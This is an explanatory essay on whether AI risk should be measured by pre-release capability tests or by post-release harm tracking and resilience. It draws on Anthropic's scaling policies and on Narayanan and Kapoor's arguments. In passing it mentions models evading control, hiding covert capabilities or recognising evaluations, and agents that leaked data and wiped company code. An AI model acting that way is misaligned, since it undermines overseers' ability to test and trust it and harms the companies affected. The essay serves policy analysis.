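# Testing AI before release or monitoring its harms afterwards: where risk measurement effort belongs

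## What is measured before release, and what after

Developers and governments judge the risk of a new AI model mostly by testing what it can do before release. Other researchers, among them the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, want more of that effort to go into studying how people actually use the model after release, what harm follows, and how well hospitals, schools and power companies cope. Almost everyone in the dispute would do some of both, but they disagree about where additional effort should go and which decisions the results should control.

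The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. People can measure the steps that lead from a model to a harm, but they can't measure the risk directly from the model.

### The chain from model to harm

A developer trains a model, usually uses it inside the company, and then releases it to users. Some users misuse it, or it fails during an ordinary task. Some of these cases lead to harm, followed by recovery. People in the field call the early stages "upstream" and the late ones "downstream".

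For example, a criminal group could realistically use an AI model to break into a hospital's network, lock its files and demand a ransom. Coker (2026) reported in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* that the security firm Bitdefender found a mix of human and AI work in a September attack on a UK school estate, in which the attackers stole financial data.

Once the model exists, its developer can measure its capabilities, meaning the tasks it can perform and how well it performs them in specific conditions. For the hospital, the number that matters is a cyber test score, such as the share of a set of hacking exercises that the model solves. A test of this sort is a capability evaluation. Testers usually run it in a controlled setting with the model's safeguards removed or weakened, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of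 it. (A safeguard is any protective measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm: training the model to refuse certain requests, say, or a filter on its answers.)

A model's propensities, the things it tends to do, need their own tests. A model may be able to hack a hospital but never try unless someone tells it to, and a weaker model may behave worse than a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. Another propensity is misalignment, in which a model uses its capabilities in ways that conflict with what people intend.

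The next stage is internal deployment, the developer's own use of the model before or without a public release. The developer can log what the model does with real files, code and network access. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell. This stage is easy to overlook, but a model that reached an outside network from a company machine could harm the hospital before any customer had used the model.

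At release, test results may start to restrict what the developer can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer is to add stronger safeguards or stop. Several developers have written such thresholds into their own policies. A release gate is a rule that allows a model to be released only if its test results and safeguards meet a stated condition. In the hospital example, the rule might be that the company can't release a model that solves more than a certain share of the hacking exercises until it can screen its customers. A risk threshold differs somewhat from both because it separates acceptable from unacceptable risk, and so requires an estimate of harm, which a score on hacking exercises doesn't provide.

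After release, the company that hosts the model can count the accounts it has blocked for suspected hacking. This count is hard to interpret because it rises both when more criminals try and when the company gets better at catching them. There is no such count for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because users run it on their own machines and the developer cannot monitor them or recall the model.

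Once attackers reach the hospital, its security staff can count attempted and successful intrusions. An intrusion with an AI system behind it is an incident, meaning an event in which such a system caused harm or came close to causing it. Establishing that an AI system was involved is hard because the hospital sees the break-in, while the AI company sees at most the requests sent to its system. The headline of CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) doesn't specify how much AI helped, since "linked" could mean anything from a chatbot that polished an email to a system that ran the whole attack.

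In June 2024 a ransomware attack hit Synnovis, a company that runs laboratory tests for hospitals in London. A hospital would measure the harm and recovery in the same way whether or not the attackers used AI. NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack* reported that the two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. The trusts could not match blood to patients for transfusions and had to use type O. Synnovis had restored all its services by December 2024, about half a year after the attack, according to the questions and answers on NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident*. The length of such a recovery and the amount of care that continues in the meantime are measures of resilience, the capacity of a system or a society to withstand harm, adapt and recover.

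### Putting the links together

For deliberate misuse, the links combine by multiplication. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build their estimates from four factors:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 50 gangs each attack four hospitals a year, one attempt in 20 succeeds, and each successful attack costs £2 million. That gives ten successful attacks and £20 million of damage a year. If a new model doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the damage rises to £80 million. If hospitals also learn to restore their systems faster, halving the cost of each successful attack, the damage falls to £40 million, but no test of the model would detect that improvement.

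A cyber test score bears most directly on the chance of success. To link scores to the other factors, Murray and colleagues had to ask nine security experts, who estimated, for one type of attack, how each factor would change as AI systems did better on hacking benchmarks. The experts differed far more about the quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts, how much damage) than about the probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed one, while the quantities have no comparable limit. Still, the factors on which the experts differed most could be counted after release, which is a fairly good reason to count them. Murray and colleagues call capability assessments "an imperfect proxy" for risk and advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

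Harm through failure has a shorter formula. Suppose the hospital itself uses an AI system to draft prescriptions, and the system gets a dose wrong. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems in use, takes over a decomposition from Srivastava and Sah:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × expected severity, given harm

Testing the system before the hospital switches it on helps estimate the formula's first term. A pharmacist who catches the wrong dose lowers the second, and a ward that quickly notices the error and treats the patient lowers the third. The formula applies only to harm that results from a failure. *R-BED* presents it as bookkeeping and does not claim that it forecasts losses.

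### Time to act against closeness to harm

Early measures leave time to act, but a good deal has to happen between them and any harm. Late measures record the harm itself, or something close to it, after some of it has already happened. In the hospital case the exchange looks like this:

| Measure | What still has to happen before patients come to harm | What it comes too late to prevent |
|---|---|---|
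| Cyber test score | Release, a willing attacker, safeguards that fail, a weak hospital network | Harm during training or internal use |
| Blocked accounts | The attacker opens a new account or switches to an open-weight model, and then gets in | The first attempts |
| Intrusions | The attacker reaches systems on which care depends | The break-in |
| Hours of lost service | Very little | Delayed tests and operations |
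| Time to recover | Nothing | This attack, though perhaps not the next |

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

The table makes the late measures look slightly better than they are, because it assumes that staff can measure harm as soon as it occurs. Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (2025) reports that the local NHS board's first figures came out in November 2024, five months after the attack, and listed five cases of moderate harm, 114 of low harm and none of severe harm. By January 2025 the count had risen to 11 moderate cases, more than 120 low ones and at least two patients with long-term or permanent damage to their health. One security expert thought even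 this was "likely just the tip of the iceberg". Claims Journal (2025) gives the same totals from NHS data obtained by Bloomberg News, and adds that details of each injury were withheld because of patient confidentiality. It took over a year to work out whose data the attackers had stolen. Late measures can therefore lag well behind the harm, and the first figures can be wrong about the worst cases.

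Lawyers and policy researchers call regulation *ex ante* if it applies before harm occurs and *ex post* if it applies afterwards. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor borrow a scheme from Marchant and Stevens that classes risk analysis and precaution as ex ante, and liability (making whoever is responsible pay) and resilience as ex post. They acknowledge that resilience is hard to classify, because it limits damage once harm occurs but requires work in advance. That work can also come after a model's release. If a hospital buys offline backups two years after a release but before an attack, an argument that treats "before release" and "before harm" as the same will misclassify the backups.

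### Three questions that people run together

Much of the dispute over testing confuses where on the chain to measure with who must act on the result and whether a release should need permission. Ordinary risk management already separates some of these questions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the standard sequence, in which an organisation first analyses how likely and how severe a risk is, then evaluates whether it is acceptable, and only then reduces it.

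Whether risk is measured before or after release determines very little about how to respond to it. Suppose testers find that a new model is very good at breaking into hospital networks. Based on the same test score, the developer could add safeguards, hospitals could fix the weaknesses that the model exploits if someone told them in time, and a government could hold up the release. A regulator could also control releases strictly without any capability test, by requiring permission for each one and granting it purely on the incident record of the developer's earlier models.

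Who must act depends partly on who knows what. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) divides duties between providers, who make a model available, and deployers, who build it into a product or a workplace. Providers know the model, while deployers are closer to the people it affects. The paper is about fairness, and its division works well for a biased hiring tool. It works less well for the hospital under attack, which may never have bought any AI. The hospital is neither provider nor deployer, but it holds the intrusion logs and the backups, and it will not see a model's test scores unless someone sends them.

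The two camps do disagree about whether releasing a model should require permission. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose release licences as a form of nonproliferation, the policy of limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, but they do not oppose testing. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they allow that voluntary evaluations before release, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. Their earlier *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) makes a similar point about red teaming, which means having people attack a model to find its weaknesses. It says red teaming cannot settle whether someone could misuse a model, since "the answer is always yes", but can warn defenders of what attackers will soon be able to do. They would thus measure risk before release and address it downstream, without making release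 depend on the results. A published reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, holds that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and objects to blanket statements that rule out work at either level. On measurement, at least, this is fairly close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position.

The other side makes concessions too. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, think AI will more likely than not match top human experts at nearly everything within a decade, so they have more reason than most to want evidence early. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they and the two Princeton researchers agree that independent auditors should evaluate AI systems during and at the end of training, and that people outside the companies should learn of safety incidents quickly.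 A licence to release is not among the essay's eleven points of agreement. The two groups expect very different futures, though the three forecasters do not speak for every laboratory or institute that tests models.

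## The case for testing capabilities before release

Supporters of testing before release believe that AI could help someone do something very hard to undo, such as start an epidemic with an engineered virus, and that a record of past harm would then come too late to be useful. A hospital can recover from a ransomware attack, and other hospitals can learn from it, but a virus that spreads from person to person might leave no time for that.

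A release can be as irreversible as the harm, since a developer cannot recall an open-weight model or add a filter to it later. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concedes in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) that its safeguards might not pass its own tests if it published a model's weights (its parameters), because a little further training would probably remove the safeguards. The most important test for an open-weight model is therefore the one that shows what it can do without safeguards, and the developer has to run it before publishing the weights.

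Testing before release also has a practical advantage, since checking a dozen developers is much easier than checking millions of users. Twelve companies, including Anthropic, had adopted a framework for catastrophic risk by early 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund). Several laws now build on such frameworks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also focuses mainly on developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installs and on how the developer tests them. He wants the law to require risk assessments, testing and audits.

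The *International AI Safety Report* describes an evidence dilemma, in response to which supporters of early testing would rather act too soon than too late. They can argue that a clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. If *n* comparable releases have caused no catastrophe, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance per release is below roughly 3/*n*. Three hundred harmless releases rule out a risk above 1% at that confidence level, but they are compatible with a risk of one in 200. The record supports even less confidence about the next model, because it will probably be more capable than the 300 before it.

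Early testing has costs as well, mainly when it holds up a model that would have done no harm. Leaving aside the cost of the tests themselves, a gate is worth having if

chance of catastrophe × share the tests catch × damage > share of releases held up × cost of each delay

Suppose that one release in 1,000 would lead to a catastrophe costing £100 billion, and that testing catches 60% of these dangerous releases. The expected saving is £60 million per release. If testing also delays one harmless release in five, at £200 million per delay, it costs about £40 million per release, which is less than it saves. If only one release in 10,000 is dangerous, the saving falls to £6 million and testing costs more than it saves. These figures are invented. Nobody knows the real chance of catastrophe to within a factor of ten, which is probably a large part of why people disagree. The savings also depend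 on the catastrophe being prevented when a model is held back, but a rival might release an equally capable model a few months later.

This helps to explain why Anthropic set its first firm threshold for weapons of mass destruction. A model that helped amateurs build them could let many more people do such damage, and the company saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". It was less sure about hacking, where defenders can use the same skills, and in 2025 it set no threshold for it.

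### A release gate, step by step

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a gate works. The company made it under version 2.2 of its policy, which groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All of Anthropic's earlier models had needed only ASL-2, a baseline that includes training a model to refuse harmful requests and securing it against most opportunistic thieves.

Full testing is expensive, so Anthropic first checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it fully tested. One trigger is a fourfold gain in "effective compute", meaning the new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training computation. The other is the passage of six months, during which people find better ways to prompt a model, give it tools and train it further.

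If a model qualifies, the testers begin with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the model, how they would do it, what they cannot do without help, and how bad the result would be. For weapons of mass destruction, Anthropic worried about people with roughly an undergraduate science degree, so a model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help such people make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it.

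The capability tests come next, with safeguards removed. Anthropic assumes that someone will steal the weights or find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's refusals. It therefore tests a version without the training that makes the model refuse, and considers what tools, extra training and expert prompting a realistic attacker could add. In one trial of Opus 4, Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. (Whether a score like this predicts what would happen in a real laboratory is a separate dispute.)

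A developer also needs a safety margin, since users will get more out of a model next year than its testers can today. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set this margin as a sixfold buffer in scale between the tested model and the threshold. The company dropped the number in October 2024. It admitted that one set of its tests was not designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods couldn't give confident predictions of that sort. Under version 2.2, the company is to make informal forecasts instead, and to argue that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold without surprising advances.

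At this point the burden of proof matters more than any score. Anthropic had to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. It couldn't show this for Opus 4, so it applied ASL-3 without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

One half of ASL-3 guards against misuse by using classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers, and by vetting users who need fewer restrictions. The other half protects the weights from criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not from a state that targets Anthropic in particular. Version 2.2, which took effect eight days before the release of Opus 4, also dropped the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's reason was that would-be bioweapon makers were more likely to get at an unguarded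 model through a jailbreak than through theft. That is plausible, but the timing looks bad because Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it.

Anthropic then has to test the safeguards themselves through red-teaming, which must show that attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently from the protected model. The company must also specify in advance what evidence from actual use would show that the risk is staying within the accepted range, so the conditions for release include monitoring afterwards. This monitoring has mattered in practice. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes how Anthropic gave the simpler chemical and biological risks a worse rating after finding a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

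The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the decision. Before going ahead, they must share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. No regulator or outside tester can veto it. If the safeguards fall short, the company can use stopgaps such as blocking answers on a topic. If those are also inadequate, it must withdraw the model or, for a security failure, delete the weights.

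The last step is to retest. When Anthropic raises a model to ASL-3, it also checks whether the model needs ASL-4, and it decided that Opus 4 did not. It reviews the safeguards at least once a year.

The gate didn't stop Anthropic from releasing Opus 4, but it led the company to add safeguards. It's still unclear whether they were necessary. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, wrote that more than nine months later, and after a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A supporter can reply that the gate exists for such cases of doubt. Karnofsky is unsure whether the resistance to jailbreaks was worth the effort, but he is convinced that Anthropic would not have achieved it without something like the policy.

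### The frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's two main rivals have similar gates. The table compares the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* with the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research; a more exploratory approach to models that evade control |
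| Thresholds | "High" (makes existing routes to severe harm easier) and "Critical" (opens new routes) | "Critical capability levels" for each field, with alerts that go off earlier |
| What a threshold triggers | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | A reasoned safety case before release, and for AI research also before large-scale internal use |
| Who decides | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
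| If rivals do less | OpenAI may relax its requirements, but must say so publicly | Google's adherence may depend on whether others adopt similar rules |

The last two rows matter most for the wider dispute, because in both cases the company that wants to sell the model also decides whether it has passed, and has reserved some room to do less if its competitors do less.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

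Anthropic's policy used to have an escape clause in a footnote, and in February 2026 the company made the idea central to the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to the industry-wide list on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

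Under Anthropic's old policy, a model that dramatically sped up AI research would have required at least enough security to keep a state from stealing its weights. Karnofsky sees no plausible way for Anthropic to reach that level in the time available without pausing development, or nearly pausing it, perhaps for years. Anthropic now recommends that level of security to the industry rather than committing to it. It remains committed to the ASL-3 safeguards it already had in place.

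Thresholds had also turned out to be hard to apply. Version 2.2 had one for a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed it, but conceded that this was getting harder to rule out and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later version 3.0 replaced that threshold with one for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

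Readers still could not tell whether Anthropic meant that AI progress would double or that researchers would become twice as productive, so in April the company specified the former. The difference is large, because doubling researchers' output need not double progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, gives an example of doubled progress. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain (three times the computation, used three times as efficiently), a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

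Version 3.4 also covers the case where AI tools greatly speed up research but other things slow it down, so the overall pace of progress doesn't change. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and its three definitions in five months seem to support this.

Anthropic now publishes two kinds of document in place of part of its old if-then structure. One is a risk report, due every three to six months, which gives the company's overall assessment of the danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on misalignment on eight claims, the first being that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One limitation it lists is that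 evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, could be more common than Anthropic believes.

The other document is a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but says are not hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people who report jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

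Anthropic still promises to delay in a few cases. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the AI-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse.

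Karnofsky, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, defends all this by arguing that the old policy was distorting the measurements. Everyone at the company knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds would force a very costly slowdown. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls as a result, but he felt pressure to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities. A company can be more candid in a risk report that triggers nothing automatically. He also thinks there is a wide grey zone between being unable to show that a risk is low and being able to convince others that it is high. A company that paused alone in that zone would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

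Supporters of gates have good reason to take seriously the objection that attaching heavy consequences to a test can distort its results. But the objection is strongest when the company that runs the test also faces the consequences of failing it. One remedy is to remove the consequences, as Anthropic did. Another is to have someone else judge the results, and Anthropic says that third-party oversight of all the leading developers would probably be best.

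Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI but give their own views, disliked Anthropic's new policy at first and then warmed to it. They still think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse. But they had never thought a pause likely. They think a company that kept the promise in its policy and then used its escape clause would have had a strong incentive to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do. Their main remaining complaint is that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them, with outside review mandatory only in narrow circumstances.

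The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is much harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on when they made important decisions. He says the new policy has no gate before release, only a promise to make a strong argument, and that Anthropic itself judges whether the argument is strong. He also points out that the conditional promises do not cover a close race against a competitor with worse safety measures, which he considers the most likely situation.

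Anthropic's old policy always had an escape clause, and the company had always said it might revise the text, so its defenders can argue that it broke no promise. Version 3.0 weakens that defence, because in it Anthropic wrote that the previous policy had committed it to making its own models acceptably safe, whatever its rivals did. Outsiders could reasonably have read the policy the same way. The new policy may well be better, but the change still shows that a voluntary condition on release lasts only as long as the company is willing to accept the disadvantages of keeping it.

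Outside review has at least produced disagreement. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the first risk report did not adequately support its argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research. Failure to make this case would have triggered stronger safeguards under the old rule, but under the new one no release depends on a critical review, even if it is embarrassing.

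### A threshold met by forecast

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared, in an amendment to the documents for its stock-market listing, that it had met its AI-research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the wording changed. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened. It based the 10 November declaration on its expectations of future models and on how fast its work as a whole was advancing, not on anything it had observed in current models. The day before the declaration, it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain.

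The two statements are compatible, because the policy lets the company cross the line if it will "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress. The wording is sensible because benchmark scores show how fast research was going when a company built its current models. By the time they show a doubling, the faster research has been under way for months. The old gate also included forecasts, in its safety margin.

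The estimated acceleration was already close to the threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic put it at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR saw the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed it.

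Still, the determination fits badly with a gate that depends on tests. A gate holds back a particular model, but this threshold describes how fast a whole company is moving, so no test of Mythos 5.2 could have settled the matter. Forecasts are also harder to check than test results. An outsider with access can rerun a test, but Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from what METR could publish, and it has not said which models it has in mind or when it expects them. The public knows that the company gave a warning, which is valuable, but not what prompted it.

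It is also unclear what the alarm requires. The policy's plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of the company's AI development and closer study of how its models behave. None of these requires a test result before release. The stronger duties, such as the promise to delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead, apply to a "highly capable" *model*, defined as one that crosses the threshold. If the company has crossed it based on models that don't exist yet, it's hard to say whether those duties have begun. Anthropic had not clarified this in a new version of the policy by 2 December, when its policy page still listed version 3.4 as the latest (Anthropic, 2026).

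Anthropic's measures since then have relied more on waiting periods than on tests. On 30 November Amodei announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Anthropic has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also describes a delay in training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports a pause in general releases, which would be a much bigger step.

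Anthropic has pledged to wait 14 days before a model starts to help build its successor. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. The wait gives testers some time with the model, but the pledge, as he quotes it, sets no result that the model must achieve before the 14 days end.

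## The case for tracking real harms and building resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly reject the idea behind release gates, that a developer can find out how dangerous a model is by studying it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the main defences against AI risk belong with the people and organisations that an attack or a failure would hit. They also want researchers to spend more time finding out what actually happens to them.

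The word "normal" is slightly misleading here, because Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades and through institutions that people could steer. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it. People can therefore intervene at many points between development and harm.

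### Why they want defences outside the model

The main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into giving up a password. Suppose the target is an employee of a large company. The attacker has an AI model search the employee's social media posts and write a friendly, persuasive email that mentions a few of them. The attacker's own program connects these steps and uses the stolen password. A marketing department might make the same requests of the model. Only the attacker's program shows that the requests are part of a crime, and the model has no access to that program. A model that refused to write the email would also have to refuse a lot of honest marketing.

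One could give the model more context, such as the user's files and search history. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this violates the computer security principle of least privilege, which gives each program access only to what it needs. It also creates another place where personal data can be stolen. They acknowledge that safety training has made models less offensive and deters casual attackers, but they doubt it will ever stop a determined one.

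The phishing example suits the case for resilience unusually well. Few honest people need help making a flu virus more contagious, so refusing those requests turns away far fewer legitimate users. A company that hosts a model can also look for misuse across conversations, and might notice that one account has requested 5,000 personalized emails to the staff of a single bank. The attacker can respond by splitting the work among several companies' models, or by using an open-weight one. The example therefore gives good reason to expect that some misuse will get past a model's safeguards, but those safeguards may still be worth having.

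A phishing email has to reach an employee, whatever its source, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defences there, with filters that catch suspicious messages, browsers that block malicious sites, operating systems that limit what an intruder can do, and training for staff. Most of these defences already exist because of human criminals. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to control dangerous materials and screen orders for them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same defences to help against a misaligned AI system, since it would have to attack the same targets.

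Defenders can use AI as well. Google has added language models to its fuzzing tools, which find bugs by feeding a program many odd inputs. If developers trained their models to be bad at finding bugs, a hospital's security staff would lose that help, while a well-funded attacker could train a model without the restriction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the calculation behind many arguments for gates, because it depends on an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. A car insurer can estimate risk from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a class of similar past events nor a precise model, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. A restriction meant to prevent a catastrophe might even make one more likely.

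A government that doesn't restrict AI releases is also betting on how likely a catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that do some good, or at least no harm, if the bet turns out to be wrong. They also argue that the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Better defences for hospitals easily meet both conditions, but in their view requiring a licence to build AI models meets neither.

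Their last objection is that nonproliferation creates a single point of failure. If a country relies on keeping powerful models in a few hands, one leak of a model's weights, or one cheaper way to train such a model, can undo the policy. Concentration also means that a flaw in a model everyone uses affects every product built on it. Worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s for much the same reason.

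Taken alone, this is an argument for more than one defence. Suppose a gate fails one time in ten and the defences downstream fail one time in five, independently of each other. An attack then gets past both one time in 50, less often than it would get past either alone. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the two aren't independent, since restricting models deprives defenders of tools and outside researchers of access. But on these invented numbers the gate would still be worth having even if it made the downstream defences useless, because one failure in ten is better than one in five. Their argument holds only if the gate fails far more often than that. They think it will, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper.

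### Four ways to govern a technology

The proposed alternative comes from Marchant and Stevens (2017), two legal scholars at Arizona State University. *Resilience* sorts approaches to governing a new technology by whether those approaches apply before or after harm, and by whether they let the technology go ahead in the meantime.

| | Permissive | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm | **Risk analysis**: estimate the risk and reduce it to an acceptable level (a new chemical) | **Precaution**: hold the technology back until someone shows that it is safe (making a flu virus more contagious) |
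| After harm | **Resilience**: limit the damage and recover (artificial intelligence) | **Liability**: make whoever caused the harm pay (a crash involving a self-driving car) |

Risk analysis, precaution and liability each have a typical weakness. Risk analysis depends on assumptions. Marchant and Stevens cite a case in which different assumptions about the same experiments on dioxins and furans, two families of toxic chemicals, led to risk estimates that differed by a factor of 1,600. Precaution tends to ignore the harm of doing without a useful technology. Liability requires proof of who caused the harm, and the company at fault may be bankrupt by the time this is established. Marchant and Stevens also point out that damages came too late to help the workers whom asbestos had already killed.

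An advantage of resilience is that it doesn't depend on predicting the harm correctly. Marchant and Stevens divide it into two parts. When a storm hits an electricity network, for example, the first is how few homes lose power, and the second is how quickly the company reconnects those that do. Narayanan and Kapoor broaden the idea slightly by counting a sudden jump in what attackers can do, such as the release of a powerful open-weight model, as a shock in itself. Resilience then includes making the shock less likely to cause any harm.

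They choose resilience for AI because they think risks are too hard to establish before deployment, and liability may be uncertain and may discourage developers. In 2017, Marchant and Stevens gave the further reason that the danger of a superintelligent AI was "diffuse and distant". That reason is weaker now, at least for the milder harms. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, lists recent cases in which AI agents leaked sensitive information and wiped companies' code.

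Marchant and Stevens also make an exception that supporters of gates can use. They think the case for acting in advance is much stronger when the likely harm is serious and irreversible, which is why they put the flu virus under precaution. Someone who believes that a model could help an amateur make such a virus can accept their whole scheme and apply precaution to that model too. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree because information about bioweapons is already widely available online, and the defences against existing bioterrorism would also work against the AI-assisted kind. The two sides therefore disagree about how much the model adds to the existing risk.

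Jackson also argues for resilience, but on grounds that don't depend on AI being normal. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little slack, however good the safety devices, because nobody can foresee every way small failures will combine. Companies are now putting fast, unpredictable AI agents into systems of this kind. Jackson therefore expects "normal AI accidents" that no test of the model alone would reveal, and thinks a country should judge AI by its benefits minus the damage from these accidents.

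### What to measure and what to build

Responding to harm requires good information about it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. As an example, they cite the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before settling the question by observing it for longer. Narayanan and Kapoor see catastrophic misalignment as a similar case, since the true risk may be zero and research could help establish whether it is. The comparison is useful but makes the problem look a little easier than it is. Observing the asteroid didn't make a collision more likely, whereas some of the evidence about advanced AI will come only from building and using it, which may add to the risk.

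Proponents of tracking real harms think the biggest gap in the evidence is how criminals and other attackers actually use AI. Researchers put much more work into studying what models could do for these people. The AI Incident Database helps, but it relies on news reports, so it covers only incidents that journalists heard about and found interesting. For example, it may include a chatbot that insulted a customer but miss an invoice fraud that AI made slightly more convincing. Proponents want governments to fund research into use and harm, and to require developers and deployers to report some of it.

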